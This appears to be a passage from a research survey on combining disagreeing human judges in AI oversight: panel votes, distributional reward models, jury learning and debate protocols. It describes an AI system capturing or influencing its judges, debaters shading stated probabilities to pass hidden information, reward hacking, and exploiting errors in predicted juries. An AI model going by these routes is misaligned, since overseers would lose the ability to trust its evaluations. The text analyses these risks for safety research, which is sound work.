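which gives only 80.0%. Without any captured panels, it would be 98.6%.

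A company that wants to be 90% sure before releasing a patch should therefore accept a 4–1 vote and reject a 5–0 vote. If 75% is enough, it should accept both. A 5–0 vote is weaker evidence than a 4–1 vote whenever more than about 1.2% of panels are captured. Unanimity is more suspicious on a large panel, because that many honest judges rarely all agree. With 23 judges and the same 5% of captured panels, a unanimous approval is almost no evidence, since it leaves the probability at 50.1%.

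#### Capture or an easy question

Honest judges also agree when a question is easy. Suppose each judge is right 99% of the time on the easy half of questions and still right 70% of the time on the rest. If 2% of panels are captured, a claim approved 5–0 now has a 96.4% chance of being true, compared with 93.5% for one approved 4–1. The company should worry about unanimity mainly on questions that usually divide its judges.

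Dewan's model fits AI oversight best when something could make every judge approve regardless of the truth. A fault in the voting software might record every vote as a yes, or tired judges might approve everything without reading it. Hu and Qu's AI panel came close to this when its invented colleagues called every text unsafe.

An AI system that can influence its judges has more reason to do so when its claim is false. Suppose it captures the panel for 10% of its false claims and none of its true ones, so that it still captures 5% of all panels. A 5–0 approval then implies only a 62.2% chance that the claim is true. Dewan considers the opposite case, in which capture is more common when the defendant is guilty, and finds that unanimity can become strong evidence again.

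A developer can look for capture by including some test claims known to be false. If honest judges are each right 70% of the time, they should unanimously approve about one false claim in 400. If 5% of panels were captured, about 21 in 400 would be unanimously approved. This works only if whatever captures the panels also affects their votes on the test claims.

The rule is much less useful if dissent is easy to fake. Someone who controls all five votes can tell one judge to object. Dewan argues that the Sanhedrin made this difficult by recording every judge's reasons, so a false dissenter had to produce an argument that others could examine. The most junior judges also spoke first, before they could defer to their seniors. An AI panel can collect votes and written reasons privately, but an AI system that controls its judges could probably invent reasons too. The rule also wouldn't stop someone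 who controls only three of the five judges and accepts a 3–2 win.

Rewarding debaters only for 4–1 wins would also work badly in training. A debater's expected reward would be 5p⁴(1 − p), where p is now the share of judges it convinces. This peaks at 0.41 when the debater convinces 80% of judges and falls to zero when it convinces all of them, so honest debaters would learn to leave some judges unpersuaded. A developer would do better to keep the normal reward and audit suspicious unanimous cases.

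According to Dewan, the Sanhedrin tried nobody under the procedure as it survives, so there is no record of how its rule worked in practice. The medieval scholar Maimonides gave a different reason for the rule, which was that a court united from the start had nobody to argue for the defendant. That concern applies to honest panels too, because five judges who agree immediately may not have looked for the objection that would have changed their minds.

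### Telling error from a difference in values

Votes alone can't establish whether judges disagree because of error or values. Suppose the same three programmers approve 200 patches and the same two object to all of them. The Community Notes model would put them in two groups whether the objectors distrusted the tests or wanted to take fewer risks. Asking judges to predict each other's votes doesn't establish the cause either. People who know an obscure fact expect to be outvoted, but so do people who know their values are unusual. If the judges expect 80% of their colleagues to accept a risk and only 60% do, caution is more common than they expected, but that doesn't make caution right.

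The developer can learn more by asking each judge two questions: how likely is a data leak, and what is the highest chance of a leak you would accept? The following answers both produce a 3–2 vote for release:

| Source of the split | Three who approve | Two who object |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Expect a 1% chance, would accept 3% | Expect an 8% chance, would accept 3% |
| Values | Expect a 2% chance, would accept 5% | Expect a 2% chance, would accept 1% |

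In the first case, the judges would all vote the same way if they agreed on the chance of a leak, so the company should have it measured. In the second, they already agree on the chance but are still split. Measuring it could still end the dispute, because all five would object if it turned out to be 8% and all five would approve if it were 0.5%. Their values divide them only when the chance is between 1% and 5%.

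These answers are not perfectly reliable. A judge who dislikes a patch for other reasons may exaggerate the risk. Asking for the estimate before the vote might help, because the judge has not yet committed to a side.

Other questions help identify the remaining causes. If each judge restates the question in her own words, the developer can see whether "safe to release" meant the same thing to all five. Asking a judge again a few days later can reveal a slip, although she may repeat her first answer from memory. Written reasons are the best way to find a shared error, because they show whether the three who approved all relied on the same list of tests. An engineer can then check whether the list covers the dangerous code.

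Judges' confidence ratings are less helpful here. A low rating may mean that a judge didn't follow the argument and needs more time or a better explanation. But a confident judge may be well informed, misled or simply certain of what she wants.

Asking all of this about every case would be expensive, so a developer could limit the longer questions to split cases and a sample of unanimous ones. The judges should answer before they discuss the case, because afterwards they may repeat the reasons that persuaded the group instead of the ones that decided their own votes.

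## Reward models that keep the disagreement

A panel of judges can answer follow-up questions about a few hundred cases, but in a training run a reward model usually has to replace the panel. Whether the judges' disagreement is preserved depends on how the reward model represents it.

### How a split becomes one score

In the standard method, people see a prompt with two answers, A and B, and choose the one they prefer. The developer pools all the raters' choices, often keeping only the majority's choice for each pair. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a predicted vote:

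P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices as well as possible. A second stage trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly.

If 60% of raters choose A and the developer uses every vote, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A six times in ten, or 60% firmly want A and 40% firmly want B, because each vote records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly.

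Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from an answer and 40% lose 10. The majority approves of it, but its average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4. The table compares this case with two others:

| Effect of the answer | Majority | Average effect | Effect on worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% gain 1, 40% lose 10 | Approves | −3.4 | −10 |
| 60% gain 10, 40% lose 1 | Approves | +5.6 | −1 |
| 40% gain 10, 60% lose 1 | Rejects | +3.4 | −1 |

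The first two cases produce identical votes, so no formula that uses only votes can determine which answer does more good than harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank answers by average benefit. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. The trained chatbot therefore leaves out information that the poorer minority badly needs. Maximising average benefit would keep that information, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

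With three or more answers, the scores may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if all pairs are compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes an answer wins against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the vote against each of the other answers. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score although most raters rank A first. The majority could make A win by falsely ranking C above B, which would cut B's average to 40%.

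Sometimes no set of scores fits the votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of people prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. To fit each vote, the preferred answer must score ln 2 higher than the other, but the score differences around a loop must add up to zero. A reward model that distinguishes answers in more detail can have more of these loops to fit. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

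### Keeping the vote share

Disagreement between raters is common in the data developers use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

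A developer who doesn't drop these pairs can give them a hard or a soft label. A hard label records a 3–1 vote as a win for the majority's answer, the same as a 4–0 vote, while a soft label records the 3–1 vote as 0.75. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that soft labels have improved predictions in several settings. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), hard labels made a classifier overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. That result comes from one dataset and one family of models, and some of the 2–1 splits may have come from one person misreading a post.

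Soft labels preserve the 60–40 vote but express it only as a smaller gap between the two answers' scores, which could also mean that everyone finds the answers about equally good. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models could distinguish pairs that had strongly divided raters from pairs that had not. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random split pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the ordinary models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every individual vote.

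The split can also disappear in the second stage of training. Developers usually reward the AI system for high scores and penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. A setting, β, controls the strength of the penalty. If the original system gave answers A and B equally often, the trained system's odds of giving A are e^(0.41/β). It gives A 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses this sharpening as "preference collapse".

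Matching the vote isn't necessarily better for users, though. If the system gave A to a random 60% of them and B to the rest, only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% would get the answer they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone got A. Knowing how people split is more useful if the system can learn what a particular user wants, or find an answer that divides people less.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, showing how the score would vary between raters. One version predicts the mean and spread of a normal curve, and another assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores.

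The researchers tested both versions on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. For the normal-curve version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it was trained on both. The researchers inferred from the drop that something missing from the data was affecting the ratings.

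The predicted range also made the reward model more cautious. On jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The fixed-scores version did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. This worked because the low scores came from people who were asked to look for harm. The same method would have penalised good answers if the low scores had come from careless raters.

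#### Fixing the scale

A normal-curve model predicts votes with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where s is the spread of an answer's scores and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a given point. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that if every mean and every spread doubles, all the predicted votes stay the same. Comparisons alone therefore cannot establish how large the spread really is.

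They fix this by adding two yes-or-no labels, or anchors, for each answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the bars are at −1 and +1. If 84% of people's scores for an answer would clear the low bar and 16% would clear the high one, the mean is 0 and the spread is 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is about 4.

Fang and colleagues trained small reward models on datasets with several ratings per pair and tested how often the models picked the better answer. The table shows the percentages for two of the four datasets, using anchors from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first two methods use the Bradley–Terry formula.

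| Training data | Benchmark | Soft labels | Hard labels | Mean and spread | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (8,000 pairs) | RewardBench | 71.7 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| MultiPref (8,000 pairs) | PPE-P | 59.3 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 58.2 |
| HelpSteer3 (20,000 pairs) | RewardBench | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 83.8 |
| HelpSteer3 (20,000 pairs) | PPE-P | 60.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 61.4 |

Anchors helped a lot on RewardBench and hardly at all on PPE-P. Some of the gain may have little to do with disagreement, because only the anchored models learned from an AI judge's labels. Those labels contain no direct information about how much people's scores vary.

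Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot. The anchored models kept working, while the hard-label model and the model with a spread but no anchors soon led to reward hacking. But the researchers evaluated the chatbot's quality with another single-score reward model, which cannot measure whether a minority of users got what they wanted.

#### Two camps

A normal curve has only one peak. For the answer that helps 60% of people by 1 and harms 40% by 10, the best-fitting curve peaks at −3.4, a score that nobody would give. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can predict several peaks. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt and the answer, until a score is left. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores. The distributions had more distinct peaks for answers on which human raters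 disagreed more. When the training data contains only comparisons, however, the researchers have to invent target scores with a fixed gap between winner and loser, so the distance between peaks can't show how strongly people feel.

Another option is to train several ordinary reward models so that the share of models preferring A matches the share of people who prefer it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), groups of two to four models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward model could. Three models that each rank the answers in a different order can even reproduce the loop that a single score cannot represent.

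These models don't necessarily match real groups of people. If 60% of raters prefer short answers and 60% prefer cautious ones, the share who want both could be anything from 20% to 60%, and anonymous vote counts aren't enough to determine the figure. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends recording who disagrees with whom, on which items and how confidently.

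### Choosing whose scores count

Once a developer has separate scores for separate groups, somebody must decide how to combine them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to do the best they can for the worst-off group:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign every rater to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices.
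3. Retrain each reward model on its own members' choices, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. At each step of training the AI system, find the group with the lowest average reward and adjust the system to raise it.

One experiment used two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy on the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

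A chatbot trained with MaxMin beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. With a single reward model trained on data where one group outnumbered the other ten to one, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. But the groups in MaxMin's training data were the same size, so the fairest comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which gave 56.0% and 52.0%. MaxMin's advantage is much smaller in that comparison, and it was measured on 50 test prompts with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

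MaxMin also has to compare scores between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores don't allow. Suppose the first group's reward model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, and the second group's gives them 0 and 1. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so MaxMin picks B. If we subtract 3 from both of the first group's scores, its predicted votes don't change, but the lowest scores become −1 for A and −2 for B, so MaxMin picks A. A developer would need a common reference point, such as each group's score for the original system's answer. And if a group formed because its members all trusted the same misleading list of passed tests, MaxMin would still avoid answers that they mistakenly scored low.

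#### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose votes count. Its example is a toxic-comment filter trained on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated from 0 to 4. Two raters of the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic 35.9% of the time. The developer sets the makeup of a twelve-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The model then draws many juries of real raters who fit that description, predicts how each person would rate the comment, and returns the verdict of the median jury.

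Predicting each person's ratings made the model more accurate. Its average error for one person's rating was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model and 0.81 for a version whose only information about a person was which groups they belonged to. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. For the average rating of ten people, the error was 0.27 instead of 0.41.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters and changed 14% of the verdicts. The software can show the smallest change in the seats that would reverse a verdict, so a developer can see how much the verdict depends on the choice of jury.

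This makes the moderators' choice of juries visible, which pooling does not, but it doesn't show that they chose the right ones. For the patch, the company could give most of the jury seats to customers whose data might leak. However, the jurors' votes are only predictions, and most raters had labelled only about 20 comments. An AI system trained against a predicted jury could learn to exploit errors in the predictions.

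### Is the disagreement real?

These methods are worth the trouble only if splits reflect something lasting about people. Zhang and colleagues believe that most do. They studied samples of divided pairs and recorded why raters might have disagreed, often finding several causes for one pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
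| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that personal preference causes more disagreement than raters' mistakes do. But they inferred the causes by reading the answers, which cannot show whether a rater would make the same choice again.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine what is lost when judgments are pooled. They recruited 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects. Three people saw each prompt with three answers, and they could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, but a method that keeps only the winner would discard all but one. Answer A won on 57 prompts and C on only 14, yet majorities accepted A on 79 prompts and C on 73.

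The 79% figure is weaker evidence of lasting differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each acceptance had been random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. Ties are also common with three raters, and giving every tie to the first answer listed would alone produce about 56 wins for A. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some describe coherent local or cultural grounds for accepting a losing answer. The study does show that an answer can lose a vote and still be acceptable to most people.

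Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some ratings express no preference. They distinguish opinions that people really hold from answers given only because the task demands one, preferences that people make up on the spot, and ratings distorted by the task itself. In one dataset, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor differed mainly in wording, but a rater gave them harm scores of 100 and 0.

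Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as reflecting no real preference and 32% as reflecting a preference made up on the spot. These percentages can't be applied to ratings in general, because they selected the cases for being inconsistent. In the harm dataset, 70.8% of ratings for equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other. The ratings with no real preference behind them tended to concern trivial content. Inconsistent ratings of value-laden content mostly reflected preferences made up on the spot, which the researchers think still carry some information.

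Ordinary inconsistency could explain a lot of disagreement. When people repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Ignoring ties, this is what we would see if everyone picked their favoured answer 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with the same preferences would then disagree on 32% of pairs. Wang and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of about 37% between raters in a well-known dataset of chatbot answers. The two figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure real disagreement, but the comparison shows why a developer needs to know how often people disagree with themselves.

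Repeating questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, can also show whether a 60–40 split comes from random answers or from two groups with fixed preferences. If every judge picks A at random 60% of the time, a judge contradicts their own earlier answer 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, which is also how often two judges disagree. If there are two groups with fixed preferences, two judges still disagree 48% of the time, but judges never contradict themselves. A developer could repeat a small share of the comparisons and keep the split in the reward model only where judges disagree with each other clearly more often than with themselves.

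### What the system should do with a predicted split

Once in use, a reward model has to predict disagreement about answers that nobody has rated. Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 on the AUROC test. They did better than ordinary reward models but were still often wrong.

Another option is to ask a general-purpose AI model to predict the disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 ways of doing this on hate speech, emotions and chatbot answers. Asking a model what percentage of people would choose a label nearly always worked better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. On items that had strongly divided people, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat comparable chat models in only 18% of comparisons.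 Such training rewards finding the one right answer, so it prepares models poorly for questions that don't have one. Reasoning step by step did help the chat models.

If the system predicts that judges will disagree because the prompt is ambiguous, it can ask the user what they meant. Suppose 60% of users mean one thing and 40% another, and a correct guess scores 1 while a wrong one scores -1. Guessing the more common meaning scores 0.2 on average. Asking first scores 1 minus a penalty for the interruption, so it is better unless the penalty is more than 0.8.

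When judges disagree about length, format or style, the system can adapt to each user once it knows something about them. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the training data doesn't identify the raters. Adapting is a bad idea when the disagreement is about facts, because the system would tell people what they already believe. Adapting is also unfair when someone else bears the consequences. For example, a programmer who is relaxed about data leaks shouldn't get a riskier patch if the data belongs to customers.

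Where people's values conflict and everyone must get the same answer, the system can choose one that divides them less. An answer that helps everybody by 0.2 would lose a vote against one that helps 60% by 1 and harms 40% by 10, but it is much better on average and for the worst-off group. Ranking answers by a low percentile of their predicted scores favors such answers. The percentile determines how small a group can block an answer. If 97% of people would score an answer at 5 and 3% at −10, its 1st percentile is −10 and its 5th percentile is 5. If every available answer would seriously harm some group, the system can decline to answer or refer the question to a person.

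Common tests can discourage systems from asking for clarification or refusing a request. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed, about as often as when they agreed. In a benchmark of real users' requests, they identified 21 prompts where people would probably disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and the AI judge preferred compliance every time. On six ambiguous prompts, one of the systems asked the user for clarification, and it lost five times. Developers who want a system to ask or refuse in such cases will have to remove them from the test or score them differently.

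## Split verdicts in questions broken into parts

In the protocols covered so far, judges rule on a whole answer, either directly or through a reward model that predicts their votes. But nobody can check every line of a big program or every source behind a long report, so some oversight protocols break the question into parts and ask people about only a few of them. The judges may then disagree about a part, and the protocol has to turn verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole.

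### Where people come in

Recursive reward modelling uses human feedback at every level. In Leike and colleagues' version, a user first trains one agent with ordinary feedback. That agent helps the user evaluate a second agent, the second helps with a third, and so on, with each agent working on a broader task than the last. For example, to train a system that runs experiments and writes research papers, the user would first train a reviewer that checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately.

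Leike and colleagues assume a single user. On a panel, a wrong majority could do more damage here than usual. If three of five judges reward a reviewer for overlooking a statistical error, that reviewer then helps every judge at the next level. Judges who would otherwise have made separate mistakes read the same faulty review and make the same mistake. Leike and colleagues list the accumulation of errors as an open question, and suggest using several agents or training agents to look for mistakes. A developer with a panel could also give each judge a separately trained assistant.

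The parts also have to cover the whole task. If nobody checks whether a paper's data are real, training won't reward the system for using real data, however many judges examine the rest. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of things to check and another look for omissions.

Debate needs people only at the end of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program while a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a library (a package of ready-made code). The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only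 has to check which version the company runs. A panel would vote only on that question, and its verdict would decide the reward for the entire change.

### Treating a split as a probability

The simplest mathematical models of debate assume that human judges always give the same answer to the same question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows for disagreement by modelling human judgment as a random oracle, a black box that answers yes to each question with a probability equal to the share of potential judges who would say yes.

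Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) state in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that the answers must be independent even when someone repeats a question. Drawing a new person at random each time would satisfy this, but asking the same five people twice wouldn't. People can still make the same error under this requirement. If a misleading list of tests fools 80% of people, the oracle has an 80% chance of returning the wrong answer.

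In doubly-efficient debate, both debaters start from an agreed plan for answering a question. One example is a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, which includes leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The debate then works as follows:

1. At each step of the plan, the first debater states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. The debaters jointly draw a random number, which neither can control, and use it with that probability to pick yes or no.
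3. The second debater either accepts the step or stops the debate and disputes the probability.
4. If it stops the debate, many people answer that one question. The first debater wins if the share who answer yes is close enough to the stated probability.
5. If it never objects, the plan's final answer stands.

Suppose the first debater gives a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in one of the studies. It wins a dispute if about three-quarters of raters find one. If it had stated 100%, it would lose even though most raters find the flaw. The debater therefore has to predict accurately what share of raters will find a flaw.

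This works only if small errors in the stated probabilities don't add up to a large error in the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the condition with a number K. If no probability is off by more than δ, the plan's chance of ending in yes must be off by less than Kδ. If a plan needs a yes to each of 100 questions, and everyone would answer yes to all of them, lowering every probability by one point cuts the chance of a final yes from 100% to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. K for this plan is about 100.

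The number of people needed to settle a dispute grows with K². Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million answers to one question, because it checks the stated probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. Constants in proofs like this are usually far larger than necessary, and checking a probability to within five points would take only about 400 people. But five judges are too few, because they would often split 3–2 whether the true share was 50% or 75%.

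The guarantee also covers only questions for which the plan would end in yes more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. A plan whose result depends entirely on one question that divides people 60–40 meets neither condition. The plan can fix this by including its own aggregation rule, such as asking 101 people and taking the majority, which turns 60% into about 98%. The debaters predict those 101 answers, so nobody has to collect them unless there is a dispute. However, the majority rule raises K from 1 to between 5 and 6, so a dispute would take about 30 times as many answers.

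The model is less suitable for disagreements about values. Each step draws a new answer, so a plan could rely on a cautious person's view of risk at one step and a bold person's at the next, and lead to a conclusion that neither would accept.

Holland and colleagues show that the tolerance in the fourth step also lets a debater shade its stated probabilities to convey information about something the judge never asked about. Each step conveys little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps while the debater's chance of winning stays high. The researchers' remedy is to compare probabilities over a run of steps, which can expose a consistent lean too small to detect in any single step.

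### When neither debater can find the flaw

Doubly-efficient debate requires the first debater to write out its whole argument in steps that people could check. Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the disputed part, but it can produce long arguments with an error that neither side can locate, a problem Barnes and Christiano ran into.

For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be practically impossible to find. A dishonest debater could say that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. An opponent who has to pick one range to dispute will probably pick one that contains no factor.

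In prover–estimator debate, first published in 2025, the prover, Alice, breaks her claim into parts. Her opponent, the estimator Bob, gives a probability for each part instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that part down further. In each round, she gains if Bob's new probabilities contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human answer replaces Bob's new probabilities.

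If one of ten parts is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. He is then certain that Alice's overall claim is false, even though he hasn't located the error. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low, so she gains little.

Bob could also defeat an honest Alice by being slightly too pessimistic about every part. Each probability would look reasonable, but together they would get a true claim rejected. The protocol therefore requires stability. If each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the overall verdict must have at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition in July 2026 because of a mistake in the original proof.

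| What the claim requires | ρ |
|---|---|
| All ten parts are true, and they are | 10 |
| Most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do | about 4 |
| Most of 99 studies support it, and 50 do | 50 |

In the second row, 17 of the 66 favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, but in the third row one wrong study is enough. When Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true, because it can't distinguish her from a prover who is hiding an error.

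In the theory here, the human answer is a fixed yes or no, so judges never disagree. A developer with a real panel has to choose how to produce that answer. Suppose 60% of judges would answer yes. If one randomly chosen judge decides, Bob does best in the last round by stating 60%. If a very large panel decides by majority, he does best by stating 100%. The theorems fit the large panel better because its answer hardly varies.

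*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. Bob can win by showing that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to errors in single parts. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part until a person judges the last part.

Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of papers support her, when no more than half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as favourable don't support her, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one. If the debate goes three levels deep with the same chance at each, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim. Repeating the debate about 190 times would catch Alice with 95% probability, even though three levels of 99 parts contain almost a million claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better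 if it treats human judgment as a black box. Honesty is also the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol guaranteed this only on average.

Training has not yet reproduced these guarantees. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts, starting both from a language model with only one billion parameters. The debates did not lead to truthful reasoning, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Larger AI models replaced the human judge and decided each final claim by majority vote over repeated checks. Guan and Hou argue that small scale is not the only cause of the failure. But they trained the estimator to make accurate predictions instead of giving it the reward that the theory specifies, so their result is weak evidence about the protocol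 itself.

### Allowing for wrong answers

Both prover–estimator debate and Li and colleagues' version treat the final human answer as correct. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to tolerate some wrong answers without knowing where they are. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. Alice wins only if her argument still holds after his changes. If people are wrong on at most that fraction, Bob can correct every mistake that would help a false argument.

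There are too many possible questions for Bob to list his choices, so the protocol freezes a copy of him at the start and asks the copy about each question separately. Testing the copy on a random sample of questions shows whether it overwrites too many answers. But the copy has to know which answers to overwrite before the debate begins, which may require it to work out a great deal in advance.

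Irving left open which set of questions ε should be a fraction of. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions but on 60% of the unusual questions that trained debaters bring them. If Bob can overwrite the answers to 1% of the questions that come up in debates, he can't correct most of the errors, and false arguments get through. If he can overwrite the answers to 1% of ordinary questions, the unusual ones might be so rare among them that he can overwrite the answer to every one. False arguments then fail, but so do true arguments that depend on an unusual question.

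A developer could estimate the error rate by having judges with more expertise and time audit a sample of questions from real debates, though this would miss errors that both they and the original judges make. The developer could also raise ε until the protocol can barely answer anything useful and then lower it a little, but that doesn't establish how often people are wrong.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, count errors among the questions actually asked during a computation. They study a single AI system that must prove its answer to a checker, without an opponent. If changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers would never change the final answer, the checker needs to verify only about 1/ε of the human answers, ignoring constants and smaller factors. No such shortcut works for all computations that depend on every human answer being right, because the checker might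 have to verify each answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which helps against independent errors but not shared ones.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that judges are mostly right. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this paper, the setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for research. One requirement is good human input. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in that input to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

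The human judgment in their sketch may be an average of several people's judgments or a sample from them. They don't specify how many judges to use or what type. They exclude questions that involve value judgments, although words like "safe" make such questions hard to avoid.

### When majorities contradict each other

Even judges who reason perfectly can produce inconsistent verdicts when a question is split into parts. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a program does what a customer asked for. It does if the code meets the specification and the specification matches the request.

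| Reviewer | Code meets specification | Specification matches request | Accept program |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both parts and rejects the whole. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on this problem, called the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can meet all four of these conditions: it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each judge, counts all judges equally, reaches a consistent verdict on every statement, and treats all statements alike. Voting on the parts and deducing the conclusion gives up the last condition, because the judges' opinions about the whole no longer count.

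Another solution is to require larger majorities, though this leaves some statements undecided. If more than two-thirds of judges accept each of two parts, fewer than two-thirds can reject the whole, so the verdicts never contradict each other. With ten parts, the threshold would have to be at least ten-elevenths, which means unanimity on a panel of five.

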